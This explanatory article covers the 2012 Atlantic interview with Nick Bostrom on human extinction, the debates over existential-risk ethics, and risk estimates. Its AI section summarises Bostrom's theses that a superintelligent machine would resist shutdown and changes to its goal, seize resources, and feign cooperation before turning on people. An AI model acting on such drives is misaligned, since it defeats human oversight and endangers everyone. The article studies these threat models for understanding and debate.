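# Ross Andersen's 2012 Atlantic interview with Nick Bostrom on human extinction

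## The interview, its two participants and its first readers

"We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction" is an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom by the journalist Ross Andersen. The American magazine *The Atlantic* published it in the technology section of its website on March 6, 2012. In answer to fifteen questions, Bostrom explained why he thought humanity was more likely to destroy itself through its own technology than to die out in a natural disaster, and why he thought society gave the danger too little attention. The technologies that worried him included artificial intelligence (AI), engineered viruses and molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical manufacture of machines at the scale of molecules.

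Most of the interview is about subjects other than AI. It can look like an early warning about AI in hindsight because Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of AI, two years later, and Andersen went on to report on the AI industry.

### The two men in March 2012

Andersen was not yet on the staff of *The Atlantic* in 2012; he joined in 2015, according to a speaker's biography, the ScienceWriters meeting's *Ross Andersen*. An undated profile from around the time of the interview, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ross D. Andersen*, describes him as a Washington-based correspondent for *The Atlantic*, a contributor to *The Economist* and science editor of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. It lists ten of his articles, on subjects such as asteroid mining, life extension, automated surveillance and drone warfare, but none of the titles mentions AI.

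Andersen often did long interviews. He told Bostrom that he had spoken with Cary Fowler of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault the week before, and he interviewed the physicist Lawrence Krauss the same year. In Scientific American's *The Consolation of Philosophy*, Krauss called his interviewer impressive and explained that the published interview was transcribed from a recorded conversation and included some off-the-cuff remarks. Bostrom's answers are similarly loose, so his papers are a safer guide where exact wording matters.

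Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. The University of Oxford gives his background as physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy. He was already working on AI. On February 14, 2012, three weeks before the interview appeared, he gave a talk at Claremont McKenna College in California titled "Superintelligence: The Machine Intelligence Revolution", according to the college's *Historical Archives* (2012). AI has a small place in the interview because Andersen asked mainly about other subjects, not because Bostrom had little to say about it.

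Andersen (2012) introduced Bostrom as a long-standing supporter of transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to improve people's lives and even their nature. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile, called the movement, which Bostrom had joined about two decades earlier, "fractious" and "quasi-utopian". In the interview, Bostrom spoke of the biological limits on lifespan, intellect and happiness, and compared present-day humanity to an infant cowering in the corner of a cathedral, with hardly any notion of the space around it. He wanted people to develop powerful technology but feared what it might do to them along the way, and his definition of existential risk reflects both attitudes.

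### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the concept of an existential risk, one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious case, but the definition also covers some futures in which people survive.

A global tyranny is one of these if it never ends. In 2002 Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an existential risk because, horrible as it would be, humanity could eventually recover from it. In 2012 he described to Andersen a kind that would count, a worldwide totalitarian regime whose surveillance technology let it weed out dissidents so well that nobody could ever overthrow it, as people have overthrown past tyrannies.

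Another case came up when Andersen asked why Bostrom opposed halting technological development as a way to stay safe. Bostrom answered that never developing the technologies that would fundamentally improve human life would itself be an existential catastrophe. This would be true even if nobody died, because people would lose the chance to become what they could have been.

Andersen also asked what "premature" extinction meant. The 2002 definition does not include the word, but *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) does. That paper already existed in 2012, and Andersen had probably read a draft. It calls extinction premature if it comes before "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach. Bostrom gave Andersen the example of the universe's "heat death", a state it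 may one day reach in which no further information processing is possible. Extinction at that point would be mature, and Bostrom would call it a kind of success.

The same paper divides existential risks into four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses for good, collapses again and again, or levels off.
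- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life originating on Earth, whatever its biology. Descendants who had altered themselves so far that they were no longer *Homo sapiens* would still count, and he thought such a change might be very desirable.

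The interview's headline is therefore narrower than its subject. The estimates of 10–20% for the century that Andersen cited covered every class of existential risk, not just extinction. The definition of existential risk also depends on a value judgment. A peaceful, prosperous world whose technology stopped advancing a little above the present level would be a case of permanent stagnation, which Bostrom considered comparable in seriousness to everyone dying. A reader who does not share his hopes for what humans might become has little reason to agree.

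### The course of the conversation

Andersen first asked why reducing existential risk might matter more than relieving present suffering, which unfamiliar dangers people might create for themselves, and why natural dangers worried Bostrom less. He then asked three questions about observation selection effects, which are biases in evidence that arise because nobody can observe a situation that contains no observers. In his replies, Bostrom discussed the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer from a person's place in the order of human births that humanity may end sooner than people expect. Andersen next asked about slowing technology down, the technology that worried Bostrom most, and the reasons for the 10–20% estimates. He followed with two questions about the simulation argument and ended with four about films and novels, technological safeguards, the word "premature", and the Kardashev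 scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they can harness.

None of these questions was about AI. Bostrom brought it up himself in five of his answers, in about eight sentences. He mentioned it as a possible source of new weapons, as a major risk in the longer run, and as something that Hollywood gets wrong. He briefly described the control problem (how to make sure that a machine more intelligent than people does what is safe and good for them), and he suggested the arrival of superintelligence as a better dividing line in history than any step on the Kardashev scale. The doomsday argument took up more space than all of this. The pictures were not about AI either. One showed an influenza virus and another a telescope for tracking asteroids.

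The interview also gave more space to the simulation argument than to AI. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before technological maturity, almost all mature civilizations lose interest in running simulations of their ancestors detailed enough to contain conscious minds, or people now alive are almost certainly in such a simulation. If many civilizations matured and stayed interested, simulated minds would vastly outnumber original ones, and anyone with experiences like ours should expect to be simulated. The argument bears on extinction because our civilization may be one of those that die out early, and because whoever runs a simulation can switch it off. In 2002 Bostrom had ranked such a shutdown third on a list of sudden ways humanity could end, ordered roughly by probability, one place above a badly programmed superintelligence.

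### The first readers

Most of the surviving online responses to the interview are short posts that link to it. The science and science-fiction site io9 published one, *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, while the interview was recent, though the page has no date. The post reprints the first three questions and answers and misspells Andersen's name. Its writer also described Bostrom as famous for claiming "that we are all living in a computer simulation". Bostrom had not claimed this, because his argument leaves open which of its three propositions is true, as he told Andersen.

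The person who posted a link to the interview on LessWrong, a web forum whose members had discussed existential risk for years, doubted that followers of the subject would find much new in it, but was pleased to see it in a "relatively mainstream publication". One commenter thought the opening was a mistake because they suspected few newspaper readers would understand why anybody held the moral views from which Bostrom started. The same commenter was relieved that Bostrom had doubts about the doomsday argument.

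Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute lists the interview under "popular literature" on its *Existential Risk* website, next to a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, and gives the correct date. Another of the institute's pages, *The Atlantic. Interviewed about existential risks* (2015), dates the interview to February and links to a March 25, 2012 post on Robert Wiblin's blog instead of to the magazine.

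The blog kottke.org also linked to the interview, under the same headline that io9 had used. *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* quotes the passage on future technologies and permanent tyranny. It adds the speculation that we may hear nothing from other technological species because each one, soon after learning to send signals into space, makes a discovery that is easy to stumble on and impossible to survive. Bostrom's 2008 article in *MIT Technology Review*, which is on the institute's reading list, had already discussed what the absence of aliens implies for existential risk.

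Both io9 and kottke.org repeated only one of Bostrom's remarks about AI, the sentence where he named machine intelligence and nanotechnology as possible sources of weapons. Readers of either post would have learned about the control problem only if they clicked through to the interview.

### How early was it?

The idea that machines could endanger humanity was already old. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Muehlhauser (2012) posted on LessWrong on March 31, 2012, traced it to the English writer Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would succeed humans as the dominant beings on the planet. The computer pioneer Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 of an "explosion" in which machines design ever better machines, and thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the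 human race.

Magazines and newspapers had taken it up as well. In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay in which Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Markoff (2000) covered the essay on March 13 of that year and singled out Joy's fear of superintelligent machines that might compete with their makers for resources. He noted that several authors, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, had recently raised such possibilities in books. Markoff wrote that warnings about unchecked technology were not new, but that they had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

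Joy anticipated much of what Bostrom told Andersen. Joy stressed that the new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Bostrom made the same point by asking what would have become of civilization if anyone could make a nuclear weapon by baking sand in a microwave oven. As a remedy, Joy wanted people to give up certain lines of research, but Bostrom called technological progress "a very hard lever to pull" and thought that giving it up permanently would itself be a catastrophe.

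Between 2000 and 2012 journalists also covered the Singularity Summits, conferences on the prospect of AI more intelligent than people. Reason (2007), an American libertarian magazine, described about 600 participants considering, among other questions, whether such an AI would turn the whole Earth and everyone on it into material for computing. The tone was often playful. Reason titled its report on a later summit in New York *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, and Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* opens with a speaker's forecast that robots will kill you and everyone you love, unless you live forever.

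Bostrom had already given a long interview on the subject, *Existential Risk (Interview)*, which ran to more than thirty pages in the first volume of the journal *Collapse*.

Andersen's interview was early, coming two years before the warnings that Shermer (2017) recalled in *Apocalypse A.I*. In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Reviewing the book in 2015, Brundage wrote that until then the long-term risks of AI had been a topic mostly for conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. He did not list magazines, though Joy had written about the risks in one for a wide public in 2000.

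As these examples show, the idea, its press coverage and Bostrom's role as its spokesman all predate the interview. The setting was less usual, at least compared with these examples, because a general-interest magazine let an academic philosopher explain the whole field of existential risk at length and without jokes about robots. Joy and the reporters at the summits had already told their readers more about AI than the interview did.

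## Is extinction risk underestimated, and should reducing it come first?

Andersen opened the interview with an objection: why should anyone spend resources on improbable future disasters when people are suffering now? Bostrom's answer did not require extinction to be likely. It turned on how many people might live if humanity survives, and it has four steps:

1. A life matters equally whenever it takes place, just as it matters equally wherever it takes place.
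2. If humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today.
3. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.
4. Even a very small cut in the probability of extinction therefore does more expected good than curing malaria or eliminating poverty.

Expected good is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. The last step also assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Bostrom described this to Andersen as the view that future generations matter in proportion to their numbers. In his 2013 paper, he states explicitly that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or doesn't exist yet.

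Bostrom told Andersen only that there could be "billions and billions" of times more people than now. In the paper, Bostrom gave figures. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at any one time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, and

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

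so a cut of that size would be worth a hundred million lives. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, which means it would take more than 160 years to kill as many.

This was Bostrom's most cautious figure, because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With both included, he put the lower bound at 10⁵² lives. Even if that number had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs give 10³⁰. The error is a factor of ten billion, but it doesn't change his conclusion, because the size of the future outweighs everything else in the calculation.

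### Do only existing people count?

The LessWrong commenter who disliked the opening of the interview rejected both of its moral premises, that future people count as much as present ones and that they count in proportion to their numbers. Many philosophers sympathize with this. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing.

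Extinction would still kill everyone alive. With about eight billion people in the world, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in extinction risk would save 80 of them in expectation, instead of a hundred million future lives. A cut of one percentage point would save 80 million. Someone who cares only about existing people can therefore make reducing the risk a high priority if it is substantial and somebody knows how to reduce it. But they have no reason to rank it above everything else in advance.

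Bostrom replied that other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent extinction. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, and he suggested that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. But he accepted that the priority of existential risk "may vary substantially among different moral theories", a much weaker claim than the one he made to Andersen.

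Bostrom has since worked out what follows if only existing people count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for people now alive to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once beats never launching whenever

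(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Waiting can still pay if safety research is reducing the risk in the meantime, though usually not for long. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months. After that, more people would die of age and disease during the delay than the extra safety would save.

In 2013 he had counted a delay of even several million years as "brief" compared with the value of getting the long-term future right. The two results are compatible because they start from different moral premises, and Bostrom states which one he is using. When he introduced the paper on a web forum, he said he had planned to analyze the timing from the impersonal point of view as well, but had left this for future work "which might never get done". In the forum version, he also warns that judging which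 timing is best overall would require considering factors the paper leaves out.

This has not reassured critics such as Häggström, who in *full speed ahead* reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The model also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people, because, as Bostrom notes, *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Few people who think extinction is a special kind of disaster would accept that, whatever they believe about future generations.

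### Tiny probabilities and living people

Another objection is that, even if future people count, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value may be a poor guide to action. If a large enough reward can make up for any improbability, a stranger could get someone who reasons this way to hand over their wallet by promising a fantastic enough reward. Bostrom had presented this problem himself in a 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging". In a note to the 2013 paper, he acknowledged that extremely small probabilities raise unresolved difficulties for theories that add up value in this way.

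The best defense is that the risk itself is not tiny. A 10–20% chance of catastrophe within a century is far higher than the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. But the objection applies to the chance that a particular donation or policy will prevent the catastrophe, which can be tiny even when the danger is large, as in Bostrom's examples involving billionths of a percentage point.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, objects to what the argument might lead people to do. *Against longtermism* (2021) criticizes the movement that grew out of ideas like Bostrom's and treats the long-term future as a key moral priority. Torres argues that if humanity's potential is worth astronomically more than anything else, then a disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors to rebuild looks minor, and harming people now could seem justified if it protects that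 potential. Torres also points out that on Bostrom's definition humanity fulfils its potential only by building very advanced technology, which Bostrom thinks is the source of most of the danger.

Bostrom had guarded against some of this. He called the priority of existential risk a rule of thumb, said there are other moral ends, and warned that people could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties. Yet he also wrote of "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and thought that some future dangers might require states to monitor every significant group or individual in their territory. His cautions limit how he would apply the argument, but they do not change its calculations, which someone else could use without the cautions.

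### What if the risk stays high?

David Thorstad, a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepted Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument and went after the arithmetic instead. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that the 10¹⁶ lives exist only if humanity gets through ten million centuries in a row. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of that is

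(1 − *r*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

For this to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* must be below about two in a million. Estimates for the present century are around a hundred thousand times higher. The reduction in risk that Bostrom presented as tiny is tiny only when spread over the whole future, most of which nobody alive can influence.

In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of reducing risk in this century alone. If a century of human life has value *v* and every century carries the same risk *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or only four centuries' worth at a risk of 20%. Removing all of this century's risk would add one more century's worth, because the next century would be just as dangerous. In this model, with Bostrom's figure of a billion people, his reduction of 10⁻⁸, made this century from a starting risk of 20%, is worth about 50 lives, compared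 with his estimate of a hundred million.

The conclusion is awkward for anyone who holds both views Bostrom expressed to Andersen, that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it matters more than almost anything else. If the risk is high, humanity's future is probably short, so there is less future to save by reducing the risk.

Bostrom can reply that he never thought the risk would stay the same. He spoke to Andersen of humanity surviving "this critical period", and his 2013 paper suggests why the danger might pass: colonies in space would put humanity beyond the reach of any disaster on one planet, fewer dangerous inventions would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would foresee threats. Thorstad calls the idea that the risk will fall the "time of perils" hypothesis and agrees that it could rescue the argument. His figures for cutting this century's risk from 20%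 to 18% show that the value of the cut depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts and how far the risk then falls. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the risk drops only to 1%, it is worth 1.6 centuries. If the period lasts fifty centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century.

Thorstad doubts that such a drop is coming. He observes that people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful still. He does not discuss the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity faces the arrival of superintelligence once, not once a century, and that a benign superintelligence might neutralize the other dangers.

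Defenders of Bostrom's argument also say that it doesn't require confidence in reaching lasting safety, because even a small chance of it leaves a huge expected value. In an online discussion, Thorstad answered that the small chance might reduce that value by three to ten orders of magnitude. He added that a chance of risk falling permanently would help Bostrom's argument greatly, but a chance of it falling and then flaring up every so often would not.

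I find it hard to see how anyone could settle this from the evidence now available.

 

### The record of survival

The interview's headline makes a separate claim, that people underestimate the risk. This could mean that they think extinction is less likely than it is, or that they give it less attention than it deserves. Bostrom mostly offers evidence of neglect. In 2013 he compared the number of academic papers on human extinction with the number on less important topics. He also argued that countries will spend too little on reducing the risk because the benefits go mainly to other countries and to people not yet born.

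Bostrom told Andersen that humans have survived for more than 100,000 years, so natural disasters are unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred. If such disasters had a 1% chance of causing extinction in each century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries would be about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1% per century, it would be 37%. Human survival so far is therefore strong evidence against a 1% risk but very weak evidence against a 0.1% risk. Craters and telescope surveys provide separate evidence that large asteroid impacts are rare.

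None of this applies to recent technologies. Humanity has no record of surviving engineered viruses or superintelligent machines, and its record with nuclear weapons covers only a few decades and includes some close calls. That is why Bostrom thought most extinction risk is anthropogenic (caused by human activity).

Even for natural risks, humanity's record of survival may be misleading. Nobody can observe their own species after it has died out, so every species that looks back will find that it has survived so far, however dangerous its history was. Bostrom compared this to fishing with a net that cannot hold big fish. Catching a hundred fish, none longer than three inches, would then be no evidence that the pond lacks big ones.

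This weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. If extinction were frequent, most observers would belong to young species, so a long history is still some evidence that extinction is rare. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark applied similar reasoning to disasters that would destroy a whole planet, such as the collapse of space into a lower-energy state. If such disasters were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late. In 2005 they derived an upper limit of about one such disaster per billion years.

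Bostrom had another reason to suspect that low estimates are too low. When scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely improbable, he noted, the chance that they have made a serious mistake may be much larger than the probability they calculated. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. This matters for exotic physics, but makes little difference to somebody who already puts the risk of extinction at several percent.

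### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is the only one in the interview that would show that nearly everyone underestimates the risk of extinction, whatever the particular dangers are. It rests on the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all humans who will ever live.

Bostrom asked Andersen to imagine two possibilities, that there will have been 200 billion humans by the end of time, or 200 trillion. Suppose they start out equally likely. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so a person alive now has a birth rank of roughly 100 billion. For a random pick from *N* people, the probability of any particular rank is 1/*N*, which makes this rank a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the smaller total becomes

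1,000 / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 99.9%.

The starting odds matter less than one might expect. Someone who at first gave the smaller total a 1% chance would end up giving it about 91%.

The self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence that many observers exist, cancels the effect. The larger future has a thousand times more people, so a person's existence favors it by a factor of a thousand. Birth rank then favors the smaller future by the same factor, so the two are equally likely again.

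Bostrom has not accepted this answer to the doomsday argument. He objected that the assumption would let a philosopher declare one theory of the universe almost certainly true just because it implies more observers, without waiting for physicists to run an experiment. But he did not endorse the argument either, telling Andersen he was "not at all sure this kind of argument is valid". One unsolved problem is whom to include in the group. If humanity's descendants change so much that they no longer belong in it, the number of humans could stay small without an extinction.

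Even if the argument is valid, it has little to do with this century. At roughly 130 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take more than 700 years.

### Where the 10–20% came from

Andersen asked Bostrom about the basis for expert estimates of a 10–20% existential risk this century. Bostrom talked about the power of new technology and did not identify the experts. He cites two sources in a note in his 2013 paper, but neither is as solid as the phrase "experts have estimated" suggests.

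For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom gave an informal questionnaire to participants at a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology each got 5%, all wars together 4%, the worst engineered pandemic 2%, and the worst natural pandemic 0.05%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people at such a conference are likely to be more worried than most.

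The other source is the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change. It assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century, in order to decide how much weight to give future costs and benefits. It did not set out to forecast extinction.

Both figures are for extinction alone, though Bostrom used them to support a range for existential risk as a whole. He said such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the right figure might be substantially higher or lower.

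### Later estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, reached a similar total in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at one in ten, and the risk from all natural causes together at one in 10,000. Ord offered these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they assume that people will take the dangers more seriously than they do now.

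The most careful attempt to collect such judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and Karger and colleagues described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear war, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. They were rewarded for persuading others.

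| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review (2006) | Extinction | One century | 9.5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe | Next hundred years | About 17% |
| Tournament experts (2022) | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, which both ranked as the greatest danger. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group changed its estimates much after months of debate.

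In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but one did so in 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI, though not a strong one, since someone who misjudges how fast AI improves may still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

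More recent estimates differ even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that building superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly doom humanity. In 2026, Bostrom did not commit to a single estimate. For one of his models, he assigned equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%.

Nobody can check extinction forecasts against results as they can election forecasts, and agreement among worried people is weak evidence that they are right. The estimates therefore cannot show that the public underestimates the probability of extinction. It takes much less to argue that the risk is neglected. In a world of eight billion people, even the superforecasters' 1% estimate implies 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people.

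## Machine intelligence and other dangerous technologies in the interview

Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey were more worried about AI than about engineered pandemics. Yet when Andersen asked Bostrom which technology worried him most, he started with biology. The rankings can both be right, because Bostrom was listing the dangers in the order he expected them to arrive.

### Viruses first, AI later

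Bostrom told Andersen that in the nearer term he worried about synthetic biology, which designs and builds organisms or parts of them. Anyone could already download the genetic sequences of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus. Machines that turn such a sequence into physical DNA were improving, and he expected that they would soon be able to print whole viruses. The next danger would be people modifying the viruses.

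Scientists have already built viruses from synthetic DNA. A team in New York made infectious poliovirus this way in 2002, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered from a company. Both teams were specialists, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet started an epidemic with a virus printed from a downloaded sequence.

Bostrom next named AI, which he said would be a major area of risk "in the longer run", once it reached human and then superhuman abilities. He also mentioned surveillance and drugs that manipulate people's minds.

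Earlier in the interview, Bostrom had described AI differently, as a technology that might lead to new weapons, though he did not say what they would be. If AI only helps people make weapons, people still decide whether to use them. Treaties or deterrence might hold those people back, but neither would restrain a superhuman machine that was itself the danger.

### Films, safeguards and the stages of civilization

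Andersen mentioned *Children of Men*, a film about worldwide infertility, and asked for other good treatments of existential risk. Bostrom thought Hollywood usually handled the subject badly. In its version of AI risk, a muscular man with a machine gun fights off an invading robot army. Bostrom blamed "good story bias", since a story usually needs a hero, an evil opponent, ups and downs, and a human victory. A disaster that kills everyone quickly, with no villain and no chance to fight back, makes a poor film, so audiences rarely see one. He made an exception for Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but he preferred to think about the risks in abstract terms.

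That advice has a drawback, because readers can check a concrete scenario for weak steps. Bostrom gave them no such scenario for extinction by AI and only said what it would not look like.

When Andersen asked about technological safeguards, Bostrom said that he and his colleagues were already thinking about ways to solve the control problem. He also listed faster vaccine development, bunkers stocked with food for a decade or more, and Spaceguard, a project that tracks asteroids for a couple of million dollars a year. He most wanted more analysis of which risks were biggest and what would reduce them. He therefore made a modest claim about AI, that researchers could start work on controlling a superhuman machine before anyone knew how to build one.

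Bostrom's last remark on AI made a bolder claim, that superintelligence divides history better than the Kardashev scale does. The scale ranks civilizations by whether they can harness the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Bostrom thought that a civilization able to harness its whole star could already spread through the galaxy, which would make the middle step irrelevant. If things went well, he said, a sphere of technology might spread from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light. Its value would depend on the lives inside it, and nobody could judge those from its size.

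### How could AI cause extinction?

Bostrom told Andersen that dangerous technologies in general might arrive "perhaps later this century", but he gave no date for superintelligence. He also did not estimate the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe or explain how it could.

Bostrom had worked out a mechanism in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper in the May 2012 issue of *Minds and Machines* that defends two theses.

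The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and no goal except to calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips. The thesis does not imply that such a machine is likely, but Bostrom thought simple goals like these would probably be easier to build in than human values.

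Bostrom argued that a machine could be brilliant at planning and still fail to grasp moral truths, even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them. This was his reply to the objection that a really intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and act on it. The reply works because he defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at planning. He chose that definition because this skill makes a machine powerful.

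The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A machine that wants more digits of pi has reason to:

- keep running, since it can calculate nothing after someone switches it off;
- stop people from changing its goal;
- improve its own intelligence and technology;
- acquire more matter and energy, from which it can build computers.

Even a modest goal might not limit an intelligent machine's use of resources. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking did not conflict with its goals.

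Together the theses explain how a machine could cause human extinction without malice. People might get in its way, and their bodies and surroundings are made of matter it could use. It might cooperate with people while that served its goal, then turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. The sphere of technology from the interview also appears in this paper, but as something a superintelligence would build in pursuit of almost any goal, including a worthless one.

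The argument holds only if the machine pursues a goal that extends into the future and does not protect people, and is powerful enough to defeat them. Bostrom's strongest conclusions are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he admitted that competition between several would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understood. His later book *Superintelligence* describes one way a machine could become that powerful. In The New Yorker's summary, an AI that learns to improve itself might soon exceed the human brain by many orders of magnitude.

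### The urn of inventions

To explain why experts put the total risk so high, Bostrom asked Andersen to imagine humanity drawing balls from a large urn. Each ball is a discovery. White balls are beneficial and grey ones are harmful or mixed, while a black ball destroys the civilization that draws it. So far people have drawn only white and grey balls. They cannot put a ball back, because no one can unpublish a discovery.

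Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to obtain that only states have built a bomb. That difficulty was luck. If sand and a microwave oven had been enough, Bostrom said, civilization would presumably have been doomed.

If there is a black ball in the urn and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it. Suppose each major discovery had a one in a thousand chance of being black. The chance of drawing at least one in a thousand discoveries would then be

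1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But nobody knows the real chance, and the urn offers no way to estimate it.

Seven years later, Bostrom (2019) used the urn as the starting point for a theory in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He replaced the sand with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He imagined Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realizing that anyone could make a bomb from these materials. In this scenario, secrecy fails because other physicists make the same discovery. Banning nuclear physics also fails, and as cities burn, governments end up confiscating glass.

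Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world became much better at policing and international cooperation. At present no state can stop every dangerous individual, and countries often fail to solve problems they share. There are always a few people willing to destroy a city. If one person in a million were willing and able, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis was true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

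He also set a lower threshold for harm than in 2012. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A technology could therefore confirm the hypothesis without bringing humanity close to extinction.

Synthetic biology is one of the paper's main examples of a field that might put mass destruction within anyone's reach. Superintelligence appears in a note about a different danger, a race between developers. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and being overtaken by a competitor willing to take more risk.

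In the interview, Bostrom feared that surveillance could lead to permanent tyranny. In 2019, however, he described a remedy that relies on surveillance, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the police can stop an attack before it happens. He gave the device the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag" and accepted that such a system could make tyranny more likely. He thought the risk might be worth taking on balance, but did not reach a conclusion.

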